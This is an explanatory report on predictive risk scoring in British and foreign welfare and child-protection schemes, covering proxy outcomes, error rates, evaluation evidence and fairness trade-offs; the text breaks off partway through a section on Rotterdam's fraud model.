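# Predictive risk scores in local welfare and child protection: what went wrong and what it shows about human oversight

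## What the systems do and why local authorities bought them

A predictive risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person, a family or a benefit claim to rank the likelihood of an outcome such as an overpaid benefit, the loss of a home or harm to a child. Since about 2011, local authorities (British councils, Dutch and Danish municipalities, American counties) have used these scores to help decide whom to check, whom to help and whom to investigate. Companies sold many of the models, and some authorities built their own. Official procedures nearly always have a member of staff review the score before a decision, and much of the dispute about these schemes concerns what that person can actually do.

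### From records to a decision in Bristol

Bristol City Council built its Think Family Database in-house. The database grew out of the Troubled Families programme, which the British government launched in 2011 to make services deal with whole families instead of one problem at a time. *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018) describes how the database operated, drawing on interviews with people who worked on it. The council joined 35 sets of records covering about 54,000 families. These included records from schools, housing services, the police and the welfare system, as well as mental health concerns and episodes of going missing, according to IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales.

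The council's analysts then trained a model on young people whom services had confirmed as victims of exploitation over the previous two or three years. The model measured how closely everyone else in the database resembled them, and each young person got a score from 0 to 100. A high score meant that a child's records looked like a victim's records, which a manager called "mirroring". Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* reported that a police data scientist, speaking at an event in early 2022, described the process as putting all the data in a bucket and using a "data-science spatula" to stir it. According to Bristol City Council, the analysts combined the model's output with a tally of known warning signs in police data to make the final score.

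The model counted only facts that raise risk. Two teenagers who missed school would get the same score even if only one had a devoted grandmother and a football team. It was the caseworker's job to consider the facts that lower risk.

Each case then fell into a risk band, a range of scores that staff treat alike. High-risk cases went to social work teams, and lower-risk cases went to lighter help, such as a youth worker. Staff saw the score beside a paragraph of reasons. A score above the line at which staff should look or act was called a flag. If the child already had a case coordinator, the coordinator heard about the flag and had to record what was being done to keep the child safe. If nobody was working with the child, the council encouraged staff to approach the family. The lead professional could also weigh the flag against what they knew of the child and do nothing.

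In one year the council allocated 243 of the highest-scoring cases to key workers. The Bristol Cable (2021) reported that by June 2021 the sexual exploitation model was flagging around 450 children. But when Dencik and colleagues did their interviews, the council had not evaluated how the scores affected frontline staff's decisions, so these figures measure activity and give little evidence of benefit.

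### How a score differs from a rule or a match

Benefit offices had two older tools, eligibility rules and data matching. An eligibility rule applies fixed conditions to facts. For example, a person who receives certain income-related benefits can qualify on that basis for Housing Benefit, which helps with rent. Data matching compares two records of the same person to find where they disagree.

The *Housing Benefit General Information Bulletin* (2018), from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's national benefits, illustrates a match with an invented claimant, Mary Smith. Her council's record shows that she receives income-related Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, but the DWP's system holds no live claim in her name. An officer therefore knows exactly what to look up. The mismatch might be a clerical slip, and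 the DWP tells councils to establish that something is wrong before they approach her.

The department sent councils risk scores in the same monthly package. The scores sorted claims into groups, each with an estimated probability of being incorrect, using characteristics associated with past overpayments. Mary Smith can be placed in the highest-risk group because she resembles people whom councils had overpaid, even if nothing in her file is inconsistent. An officer who receives only a score therefore has no particular fact to check, which makes a mistaken score much harder to correct than a mistaken match.

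### What a high score sets off

In benefit administration, a higher score means a claimant must give more proof. The department opened this scheme, called risk-based verification, to all local authorities in April 2012. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that a low-scoring claimant might only have to show copies of documents, while a high-scoring one had to produce originals and might get follow-up calls or a home visit. The factors in one supplier's model included the claimant's age, gender, number of children, council tax band and previous claims. The department also set targets of 25% of claims at medium risk and 20% at high risk (Big Brother Watch, 2021). The share of claimants facing closer scrutiny therefore depended on these targets as well as on any estimate of how much fraud there was.

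Authorities use homelessness scores, by contrast, to find people who may lose their home, or who will fare worst without one. A high score brings an offer of support or a higher place in the housing queue, so errors usually do the most harm to people whose scores are too low.

Risk scores have a wider range of uses in children's social care. Hackney, in east London, worked with the company Xantura on a system for finding families who might need early help. By 2018 it was producing a monthly list of 10 to 20 families, the council's head of service for children told Community Care, a trade publication for social workers. Staff then decided whether and how to act. They might only tell an agency already in touch with a family about the family's other difficulties. The stakes are higher in call screening, where the score informs the decision whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment,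 because an investigation can end with a child's removal from home.

### The vocabulary of error

Suppose an authority scores 10,000 families, and serious harm will occur in 200 of them. The model flags 500 families. These numbers are invented.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

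The 380 flagged families in which no harm occurs are false positives, and the 80 unflagged families in which harm does occur are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all families in which harm occurs, which is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged families in which harm occurs, which is 120 out of 500, or 24%. Recall is the share of families in which harm occurs that the model flagged, which is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

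Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right in 95.4% of cases (9,540 families), while a model that flagged nobody would be right in 98%.

Most of the trouble comes from the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags (380 out of 9,800, or about 3.9%). Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

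With *b* at 2%, this gives a precision of 24%. If *b* rises to 20% while *r* and *f* stay the same, precision rises to about 79%. This is only because there are more true cases to find; the model is no better at telling the two groups apart. A tool that performs respectably on benefit errors, which are fairly common, can therefore produce mostly false alarms on severe child abuse, which is rare. Raising the threshold for a flag usually means that fewer harmless families are flagged but more children at risk are missed, and lowering it usually has the opposite effect.

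Real schemes seldom provide all the figures needed to calculate both precision and recall. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) reported a 2019 pilot in which 16 councils carried out full reviews of claims that a model had rated high or medium risk. About 64% of the high-risk reviews changed the award, against 22% of the medium-risk ones. These percentages measure precision if a changed award is the outcome of interest, and they show that the model's ranking was informative. The pilot did not include reviews of low-risk claims to check how many were also wrong, so recall cannot be calculated. Bristol tracked both measures every week, with an alert to rebuild the model if the combined figure fell too low.

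### The buyers' reasons

Buyers mentioned money in nearly every account they gave. Hackney's head of finance argued in Public Finance's *Calculating a positive future* (2015) that predicting maltreatment would create more work at the start, when help is cheap, but that the council would recover the cost by avoiding expensive interventions later, above all taking children into care. The article acknowledges the weak point in this argument. To claim a saving, the council had to show that the bad event would very likely have happened without its help, and then estimate the cost of that event. Hackney used low, middle and high scenarios to deal with this.

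Sunderland hired the data firm Palantir in 2014 to provide an "intelligence hub" as part of a plan for efficiency savings. The contract was worth £4.5 million, and the council later said it had held no review and did not know how much it had saved, according to The Guardian's *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions*. Some deals gave the council less reason to ask whether the model worked. Gillies, Gardner and colleagues, in *Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics*, obtained a commissioning document from Barking and Dagenham in east London for a £1.25 million contract with Xantura and the consultancy EY. The council had budgeted £550,000, and the rest was to come from savings that the suppliers themselves identified.

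Demand was rising while budgets fell. Community Care described growing numbers of children on child protection plans and in care, and drastic cuts to the early help that might have prevented them from getting there. In Bristol, a manager told Dencik and colleagues that the team receiving concerns about children had "far too much traffic coming through". A ranking appeals to teams with more cases than they can handle because they have to choose which to look at first.

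Past deaths were another argument for the systems. The developers of Hackney's system pointed to Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old whose carers killed her in London in 2000; Peter Connelly ("Baby P"), a toddler who died in 2007; and Fiona Pilkington, who killed herself and her disabled daughter that same year after long harassment by local youths. In their view, these cases showed agencies failing to share what they knew and to act on it. This is a strong argument for joining records but a weaker one for scoring people, because a social worker who can see police call-outs and school absences on one screen already has most of what was missing. Manchester's database was built largely around giving caseworkers that combined view. The Bristol Cable (2026) reported that the non-profit Social Finance reviewed Bristol's database and concluded that it could help child protection staff respond sooner,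 but called the risk models its "weakest element".

Some buyers also distrusted unaided judgement. Bristol's manager said that professionals already found it self-evident that certain circumstances precede certain harms, but that none of this was on a "scientific footing". The council also insisted that a score must never replace the professional's assessment. Both positions are reasonable, but they are in tension. Staff should defer to the score fairly often if it is meant to correct their inconsistent judgement, but should feel free to overrule it if their judgement is meant to correct the score. Buyers rarely specified which should prevail when the score and the professional's judgement differed.

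### How many councils used them

Nobody kept a register of these systems in Britain, so every count is an estimate. In late 2012, 30 of the 209 authorities in DWP's *Local Authority Insight Survey* were using risk-based verification, and more than half did not intend to start. Privacy International's *British local authorities adopt predictive analytics to identify need for child services* reported that at least five authorities were developing predictive systems for children's services in 2018, with data on at least 377,000 people.

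The Guardian counted many more in 2019, finding that 140 of 408 councils had bought software to help with decisions on benefits, child abuse, school places and other matters. In July 2021 Big Brother Watch, drawing on more than 2,000 freedom of information requests, estimated that councils' fraud models had scored 540,000 benefit applicants, and that tools predicting abuse, homelessness or joblessness had processed data on more than 250,000 people. Over 50 councils were then using fraud scores, and about 30 had dropped them in the previous four years. Big Brother Watch campaigns against these systems, but it explained how it reached the 540,000 figure, which is the number of Housing Benefit recipients living in areas that used the scheme. It thought the true figure was probably higher.

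These totals measure different things, so a rise from one to the next is only weak evidence of growth. A count can change a lot depending on the definition used. When Gillies and colleagues asked English councils about children's services, 76 of 149 said they used data analytics, although every council in the Troubled Families programme had to link records to identify families and claim its funding. Predictive scoring of child protection referrals, as opposed to data linking in general, was uncommon.

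The table lists the main British schemes and several from abroad. The foreign entries and Hackney's dates come from *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of systems that governments paused or cancelled. Information about the end of Bristol's scheme comes from a council disclosure to The Bristol Cable (2026).

| Place | System | Years | Purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
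| Bristol, England | Exploitation models in the Think Family Database | By 2018 to 2023 | Find children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation | Council shut both models down in May 2023 |
| Hackney, England | Early Help Profiling System | 2015–2019 | Find families in need of early help | Council dropped it |
| Many British councils | Risk-based verification | From 2012 | Set how much proof a benefit claimant must give | About 30 councils had dropped it by 2021 |
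| Great Britain | Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative | Relaunched 2020 | Choose claims for full review | Compulsory for councils since 2022 |
| Netherlands | System Risk Indication (SyRI) | 2014–2020 | Detect welfare fraud | Ended after a ruling that it violated human rights |
| Gladsaxe, Denmark | Gladsaxe model | 2017–2018 | Find children in need of support | Denmark decided not to pursue it |
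| Illinois, United States | Rapid Safety Feedback | 2015–2017 | Identify children at risk of serious harm | State agency stopped using it |
| New Zealand | Predictive risk modelling | 2012–2015 | Identify children at risk of abuse and neglect | Government decided not to use it |

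## What the scores predicted and how often they were wrong

A model can learn only from recorded outcomes. No authority has a complete list of the children who are being abused or the claimants who are lying, so developers train the model to predict a proxy outcome, which is a recorded event that tends to accompany the harm. This adds a second source of error, because a model can predict the proxy well even if the proxy tracks the harm badly. An error rate calculated from an agency's own records measures only how well the model predicts the proxy.

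### Foster care as a stand-in for abuse

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help screen calls about child maltreatment since August 2016. The tool draws on the county's records about everyone named in a report and scores each child from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk of entering foster care within two years. Each point covers five per cent of referrals, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five per cent. Call screeners see the highest score among the children in the report and weigh it with what the caller has told them.

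The designers had few alternatives to predicting removal from home. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues wrote in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that true rates of maltreatment are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", so the designers had to use measures that the child protection system itself defines. Among those, removal at least marks serious cases, since a court has to order it. In *Better Together* (2026), Grimon and Mills give much the same reason for a similar tool that they tested elsewhere in the United States, writing that caseworkers have some discretion over foster care, but that it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern an agency has. Removal is also common enough to train a model on. According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), about 9% of the children named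 in reports between March 2010 and April 2014 entered foster care within two years. A child's death would be a far more certain sign of harm, but one county has too few deaths to train a model on.

The first version of the tool also used a second proxy, which was whether somebody would report a child again within two years after the county had decided not to investigate. Screeners saw whichever of the two scores was higher. About half of all children in the county's data were reported again, and a new report can mean very little. A custody dispute, for example, may lead to repeated calls about the same issue. The reporting stage was also the most racially disproportionate part of the process, and screeners did not recognise many high-scoring cases as needing investigation. Vaithianathan and colleagues found no sign in hospital records that this model added anything to the foster care model.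 The county dropped it from the second version in December 2018, after screeners had used it for more than two years.

Foster care placement is a better proxy for maltreatment than a phone call, but it still depends on the agency's decisions. A child enters care because a caseworker visited, judged the home unsafe and persuaded a court. A model trained on placements predicts which families the agency would tend to separate, whatever mixture of danger, habit and error lay behind its past decisions. The designers conceded that there were "valid concerns" that such models predict how institutions respond to a family instead of the underlying risk to the child. The ACLU of Washington (2023), a civil liberties group, similarly objects that tools described as predicting maltreatment do so only indirectly.

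Accuracy is measured by whether the county removed the child, which can differ from whether the child was in danger. If a parent beats a child for years and nobody finds out, a low score counts as correct. If the county removes a child on weak evidence, a high score counts as correct. If a caseworker visits a high-scoring family, arranges help and leaves the child safely at home, the score counts as a false positive. Once the tool is in use, a high score also makes an investigation more likely, and most removals result from an investigation, so the model may help cause some of the removals it is credited with predicting.

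This is harder to sort out because of the selective labels problem, which is that outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to investigate. Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records, each covering one child in one report, and trained and tested the model on the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. But the tool scores every incoming call, including the kind that screeners used to turn away. In the county's earlier figures, 13% of investigated children entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those whose reports screeners had set aside. The screeners may have picked out the children in greater danger, or caseworkers may have found more reasons to remove children whose homes they had visited. Both are likely, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributed. Investigations are also unevenly distributed. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit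 of the Allegheny tool, cites an estimate that more than half of Black children in the United States will be subject to one.

People can easily lose sight of the proxy once a tool is running. Allegheny County once told the public that the tool predicts whether a child will "later experience a foster care placement". The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A screener who believes the current description has good reason to defer to a score of 20, while one who has the earlier description in mind knows that the score partly reflects what colleagues did to similar families.

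### Checking the score against hospital records

Vaithianathan and colleagues tried to answer the circularity objection by linking the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most local children use. Caseworkers do not decide which children get injured, so a link between scores and injuries would be evidence that the scores reflected something besides the agency's habits. The team compared children's hospital records after high-risk referrals with records after all other referrals. An odds ratio of 1.73 means that the odds of the event were 73% higher in the high-risk group.

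| Hospital encounter after referral | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.67 to 1.80 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.34 to 1.59 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.48 to 1.97 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.95 to 1.61 |

The table includes cancer as a placebo test. Abuse does not cause cancer, so a score that tracks abuse should be unrelated to it. The designers found no strong correlation and concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

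That conclusion looks too strong for these numbers. Childhood cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise. The interval includes both no association and an association larger than the one for abusive injury. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 and statistically significant. This may be because high-scoring children are in worse health generally, or because their families use this hospital more. Another slight difficulty is that the association is weaker for abusive injuries than for all injuries, which include ordinary accidents.

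Still, the check was worth doing, and few agencies have attempted anything like it. It suggests that the score carries some information about children's wellbeing that caseworkers did not create. But the odds ratio for the outcome closest to abuse is a modest 1.46, so much of what the model predicts may still be the agency's own decisions.

### Labels made from past investigations

Benefit fraud models have the same weakness. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants and 50 incorrect claims. The benefit office distrusts the first neighbourhood, so it checks half the claims there and a tenth of those in the second. If staff pick claims at random within each neighbourhood and catch every error in the claims they check, they will find about 25 incorrect claims in the first and 5 in the second. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct will rate people in the first neighbourhood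 as about five times as risky, although the true rates are identical. The office then sends more investigators there, and they find more incorrect claims.

Analysts can avoid that mistake by training only on checked claims, but this works well only if staff chose the claims at random, and investigators mostly choose claims they find suspicious. Checking a random sample that includes people with low scores solves this problem. The British pilot described earlier left out low-risk claims, so its results could not provide such a sample.

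The label can also mix fraud with honest mistakes. An overpayment may come from a lie, a misunderstanding or a clerical error by the council. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a page by British campaigners, complains that official fraud figures have included error and claimants' failure to supply evidence. A model trained on such a label may predict who struggles with forms. If staff read its score as the probability of dishonesty, they will treat confused people as suspects.

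A case in Japan shows the danger of relying on a low score of this kind. In 2020, Mie Prefecture introduced an AI system that used data from about 13,000 past cases at child consultation centres. It showed staff the proportion of previous cases in which officials had taken the child into temporary custody. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a four-year-old girl died after the prefecture, relying on the system's assessment, decided against taking her into custody; police arrested her mother on suspicion of causing the fatal injuries. One death does not establish an error rate, but the score measured officials' past decisions rather than the danger to this girl. If officials had been too slow to remove children in the past, the score would have understated that danger.

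In early 2025 Japan's Children and Families Agency decided to delay, rather than cancel, the national rollout of an AI tool that the national government has been developing to detect child abuse. Sakamaki (2025), in *Lessons from a Japanese fiasco on AI tool for child abuse detection*, treats the decision as a warning for other Japanese organisations adopting the technology.

### A test in four English councils

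The most useful British evidence on how often such models predict correctly comes from What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation. Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and colleagues there spent 18 months building models with four councils, in the North West, the South West, the West Midlands and the South East, and published the results in September 2020.

Each council supplied between three and seven years of data, and its practitioners chose two outcomes to predict. One model estimated whether a case that social workers had closed without action would return within 12 months and then escalate to a child protection plan or to care. Another estimated whether a child would enter care between one and 12 months after an assessment. All eight outcomes were steps taken by the council, so "at risk" in this study meant that the council later escalated the child's case. The team compared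 four designs, which differed in whether the model could use the text of social workers' reports and in whether it had to predict later cases from earlier ones, as it would in real use.

The researchers set their pass mark before they began the analysis. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports that it was an average precision of 0.65. To calculate average precision, one goes down the model's ranking from the top, notes at each true case what share of the cases so far are true, and averages those shares. If the true cases rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and their average is 0.6. The team said 0.65 was lower than it would want before putting a model into practice.

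None of the 24 models met the study's standard for success. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and that when they flagged a child, they were wrong six times out of ten. Adding text from social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse. Sanders had expected the text to help because it had in earlier research in a single borough, and suggested that written records are especially prone to change as staff leave and practices evolve.

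Ten of the 24 models would have looked acceptable on a more popular measure, the area under the curve (AUC), where they scored above 0.65. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen child who later had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers called the ten models' results an "easy win" because they mostly reflected success in recognising children who were not at risk. The eight outcomes occurred in between 2% and 17% of cases, and seven of them in 7% or fewer. When an outcome is this rare, a model can correctly give low scores to most children who will not have it, and still be wrong about most of the children it scores highest.

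This matters for the Allegheny results, which the designers reported mainly as AUC. The second version scored 0.76, which would have cleared the 0.65 mark on AUC but doesn't show whether the tool would have cleared the What Works mark on average precision. The figures reported for the earlier version, about 0.77 to 0.78, were slightly too high. The team had split the records so that no child appeared in both the training data and the test data, but siblings could be on opposite sides, so the model was tested partly on families it had been trained on. *The Misuse of AUC* (2023) argues more generally that developers of high-stakes risk tools use this measure for a purpose it was not meant to serve.

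### Two figures that people misquote

Secondary accounts have misreported these results. *Automating analysis*, a University of Oxford workshop summary, gives the pass mark as "65% accuracy", but the pass mark was set on a different measure. A model that flagged nobody would have passed a test of 65% accuracy.

Rights for Children attributes the numbers to the "best model", although they are averages, and presents them under the heading of a different, American study. It also says the model wrongly flagged three out of five children who did not need help, when in fact three out of five flags were wrong. The two claims sound similar, but a worked example shows how much they differ.

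Suppose 500 out of 10,000 children are at risk. A model with the average What Works results would flag 250 children, of whom 100 are at risk and 150 are not, and would miss the other 400 who are at risk. If it instead flagged three out of five of the 9,500 children who were not at risk, it would send social workers to the families of 5,700 children unnecessarily, and no council could operate such a system. The model's actual errors are harder to notice, because a council can manage 150 unnecessary flags and the 400 missed children do not appear on any list.

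In the terms introduced earlier, precision is 40% and recall is 20%. About 1.6% of the children who are not at risk get a flag. Keep that 1.6% and the 20% recall fixed, and change only how common the outcome is:

| Base rate | Children at risk | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 158 | 8 | 1% |
| 2% | 200 | 40 | 155 | 160 | 21% |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 150 | 400 | 40% |
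| 17% | 1,700 | 340 | 131 | 1,360 | 72% |

At a base rate of 17%, the highest in the What Works study, nearly three-quarters of the model's flags are correct. A supplier could honestly advertise that figure, even though the model also misses 1,360 children. When the outcome is very rare, the flags are almost useless. Partners for Our Children, an American child welfare organisation, estimated that more than 99% of the families flagged by a statistical tool for deaths from maltreatment would be false positives. This is consistent with the model in the table, which would be right in about one flag in 800 if one child in 10,000 were to die.

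The table holds recall and the false positive rate fixed to isolate the effect of how often the outcome occurs. In a real model, both would change with the outcome, since some outcomes are easier to predict than others. The table still shows why a council should check how often the event occurs among its own cases before relying on a tool's record elsewhere.

In the worked example, 5% of all children are at risk and 40% of flagged children are, so a flagged child is eight times as likely to be at risk as the average child. The What Works study therefore doesn't show that the models were no better than guessing, a possibility CYP Now advised practitioners to consider. A missing flag is weak evidence that a child is safe, because about 4% of unflagged children are also at risk, compared with 5% of all children. The researchers' main worry was that a low score might nonetheless discourage a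 social worker from pursuing a valid concern.

The ADCS, which represents directors of children's services in England, rightly replied that the study did not try to answer whether such methods could ever work, and the researchers agreed. For just over half of the models, data on more cases might have improved performance, although data from further back in time probably would not have. Sanders told Community Care that it was now up to anyone who claimed that prediction worked to publish how well their models performed.

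### More data and more teams

A large research competition in a neighbouring field, the Fragile Families Challenge, had already tested whether poor records or the choice of team could explain results like those of the four councils. It used a long-running American study that had followed the children of more than 4,000 families, many with unmarried parents, from birth. Research teams received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each child and tried to predict six later outcomes, including eviction, material hardship and whether the child's main carer took part in job training.

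The organisers received 160 submissions and compared them with a benchmark, an ordinary regression with four predictors that an expert had selected. According to the research organisation MDRC, even the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than the benchmark. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

This is stronger evidence than any single failed model, because so many teams worked on the same problem with whatever methods they liked. Lack of skill is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests that adding variables improves predictions little once a model has a few strong predictors. That is discouraging for a council that buys a 35-source data warehouse in the hope of better scores. The comparison is limited, though, because none of the three outcomes just mentioned is abuse, the data came largely from research surveys,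 and the methods are several years old. Newer methods may predict better from the same records, but they cannot use information the records lack, and much of what decides a family's next two years (a new partner, a lost job, a grandmother who moves in) has not happened yet when the model makes its prediction.

It is hard to tell whether newer child welfare models do better because, six years after Sanders asked for openness, their developers still seldom publish the necessary figures. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026), in *Beware the algorithm*, searched 5,393 records and found 37 empirical studies of predictive analytics in children's social care. Most gave limited information about how the developers had built the model or how often it was wrong.

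### Does a better ranking reduce harm?

Supporters of risk scores reply that a score only has to do better than what authorities already do. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the US federal agency responsible for child welfare, takes this view. Its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that the manual questionnaires most American agencies use have "minimal predictive accuracy" and that automated models are more accurate, more consistent and much less work. In 2026 ACF also awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot such models. According to Allegheny County's summary, the ethics reviewers it commissioned concluded that its tool was more accurate than the alternatives at the time, and that declining to use the most accurate measure would raise ethical issues of its own.

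The usual argument is that the model ranks cases better than staff do, so using it reduces harm. Getting from better ranking to less harm requires five claims.

1. The model ranks cases by the proxy outcome better than staff do.
2. Cases that rank high on the proxy also rank high on actual harm.
3. Staff who see the score make better decisions than they would have made without it.
4. Acting on the cases with the highest risk prevents the most harm.
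5. The harm prevented is greater than the harm done to families whom the score wrongly flags.

There is decent evidence that the model ranks cases better than a paper questionnaire does. Comparing it with experienced staff is harder, because they hear the caller and may know the family, and the model has neither advantage. Selective labels also spoil the comparison. When a screener sets aside a report that the model would have flagged, nobody visits the family, and usually nobody learns whether the screener was right. The link between the proxy and actual harm rests on evidence such as the Pittsburgh hospital data, which show a real but moderate association.

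Even a highly accurate model can fail if staff ignore its scores or follow them blindly. The most encouraging evidence on how staff use scores comes from a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills. Children whose cases went to teams with access to the score later had fewer hospital admissions for injury. The trial's estimates also suggest that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

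The same trial casts doubt on the idea that the highest-risk cases should come first. Children did better even though the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that this was because the model predicted only the level of risk, while staff also considered how much good a visit would do. The family at highest risk is not always the one a visit would help most. Suppose one family has a 40% risk of serious harm, but several agencies are already involved and another investigation would lower the risk only to 38%. A second family has a 15% risk, which a visit would lower to 5%. A ranking by risk puts the first family ahead, although a hundred visits to families like it would prevent two cases of harm and a hundred visits to families like the second would prevent ten. Predicting risk more accurately would not fix this, because the authority needs to know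 how much a visit would reduce the risk, and the model does not predict that.

The last claim, that the benefits exceed the harm to wrongly flagged families, has the least evidence. Burke and colleagues found that studies rarely examined the harms of false positives. An investigation can frighten a family and make parents wary of asking for help, and in a few cases it ends with a child being wrongly removed. An authority that has never tried to measure these harms has no basis for claiming that the benefits outweigh them.

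So the argument is incomplete as its supporters state it, though a good trial can support the conclusion without proving every step. The most persuasive version makes a more modest claim, that deciding which referrals to look at first requires less accuracy than judging a family. If a council can visit only 250 of 10,000 families, choosing at random would reach 12 or 13 of the 500 children at risk, while the model in the worked example would reach 100. A score that is wrong for 60% of the families it flags would not justify removing a child, but it may be a sensible way to decide which families to visit first.

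At the Oxford workshop, Gary Davies, who managed the development of predictive models at Somerset County Council, suggested using them to target early help rather than in social work proper, where staff already know that the risks are high. An unnecessary offer of help does a family far less harm than an unnecessary investigation. Even so, only 26% of the 129 social workers whom What Works polled supported this use, though it was the most popular of the options.

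Comparing the model with random choice overstates its value, because no council chooses families at random. A better comparison is with how many of the 500 children at risk staff would have reached with the same 250 visits. The model reaches 100. If staff would have reached 60, the score is useful, but if they would have reached 120, following it leaves 20 more children without a visit. Few authorities have tried to find out how many their own staff would reach. The lower standard of accuracy also applies only while the score is used to give families extra attention. Once staff treat a low score as a reason to close a case, they are using it to judge the family, and 400 of the 500 children at risk have low scores.

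## Discrimination in the scores and attempts to remove it

The error rates given so far are averages over everyone a model scores, but the rates can differ widely between groups. A model that wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants overall might wrongly flag 4% of those born in the country and 20% of those born abroad. Critics often mean a gap like this when they call a score discriminatory, but they also use the word for other gaps, and closing one gap can widen another.

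### Three kinds of equality

Take two groups of claimants. For each group, count the correct flags (TP, for true positives), the wrong flags (FP), the honest claimants whom the model leaves alone (TN) and everyone in the group (N). Then

flag rate = (TP + FP) / N

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Equal flag rates, which researchers call statistical parity, mean that the model flags the same share of each group. This matters to people who object to their group being checked more than others, whatever the checks find. Equal false positive rates mean that an honest claimant runs the same risk of a pointless investigation in either group. Equal precision means that a flag is equally good evidence against a member of either group. If precision is lower for migrants, an officer who treats all flags alike will be too suspicious of the migrants who are flagged.

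An authority might reasonably want all three, but it cannot have them all at once when the base rates differ. Suppose each group has 100 claimants, with 30 incorrect claims in group A and 10 in group B. The table shows three invented models, each achieving one kind of equality.

| What is equal | Group | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flag rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
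| Precision | A | 18 | 18 | 36% | 26% | 50% |
| | B | 6 | 6 | 12% | 7% | 50% |
| False positive rate | A | 18 | 7 | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| | B | 6 | 9 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Flag rate | A | 15 | 5 | 20% | 7% | 75% |
| | B | 7 | 13 | 20% | 14% | 35% |

If the same share of flags is correct in both groups, an honest person in group A is almost four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. If both groups are flagged at the same rate, an honest person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A, and most of the flags in group B are wrong.

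A better model would not get around this. Write *s* for the flag rate, *q* for precision and, as before, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags is *s*(1 − *q*), the flagged people who turn out to be honest. It is also *f*(1 − *b*), the honest people who get a flag. So

*s*(1 − *q*) = *f*(1 − *b*).

If two groups have the same *s* and the same *q*, the left side is the same for both. If *b* differs, *f* has to differ as well, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) uses what is in effect the earlier formula for precision, rearranged, with *r* for recall:

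*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × *r*.

If a score has equal precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate and recall cannot both be equal across the groups. The paper used this to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending. In the data at issue, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not have the same error rates for both groups.

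Some researchers distrust the false positive rate as a measure of harm. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate depends on who belongs to the group as well as on how the model treats them. Suppose 70 more people with plainly correct claims join group A in the top row of the table, and the model flags none of them. The false positive rate halves, from 26% to 13%, although the same 18 people are still investigated needlessly. An authority can sometimes even lower a group's rate by making its predictions for that group worse.

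The arithmetic also assumes the base rates are accurate, but they come from an agency's records and may partly reflect where officials looked, as with the two neighbourhoods described earlier.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

Bias can enter a score in several ways. Developers may give the model a protected trait, such as sex. They may leave the trait out but include a stand-in for it, such as fluency in Dutch, which is correlated with where a person's family came from. Or the model may learn from past investigations that fell more heavily on one group. Deleting a protected trait stops the model from using it directly. Deleting a stand-in helps only if no other variable carries the same information, and deleting variables does not correct for skewed investigations.

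Rotterdam's model had all of these problems. The city built it with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. In an average year, officials investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

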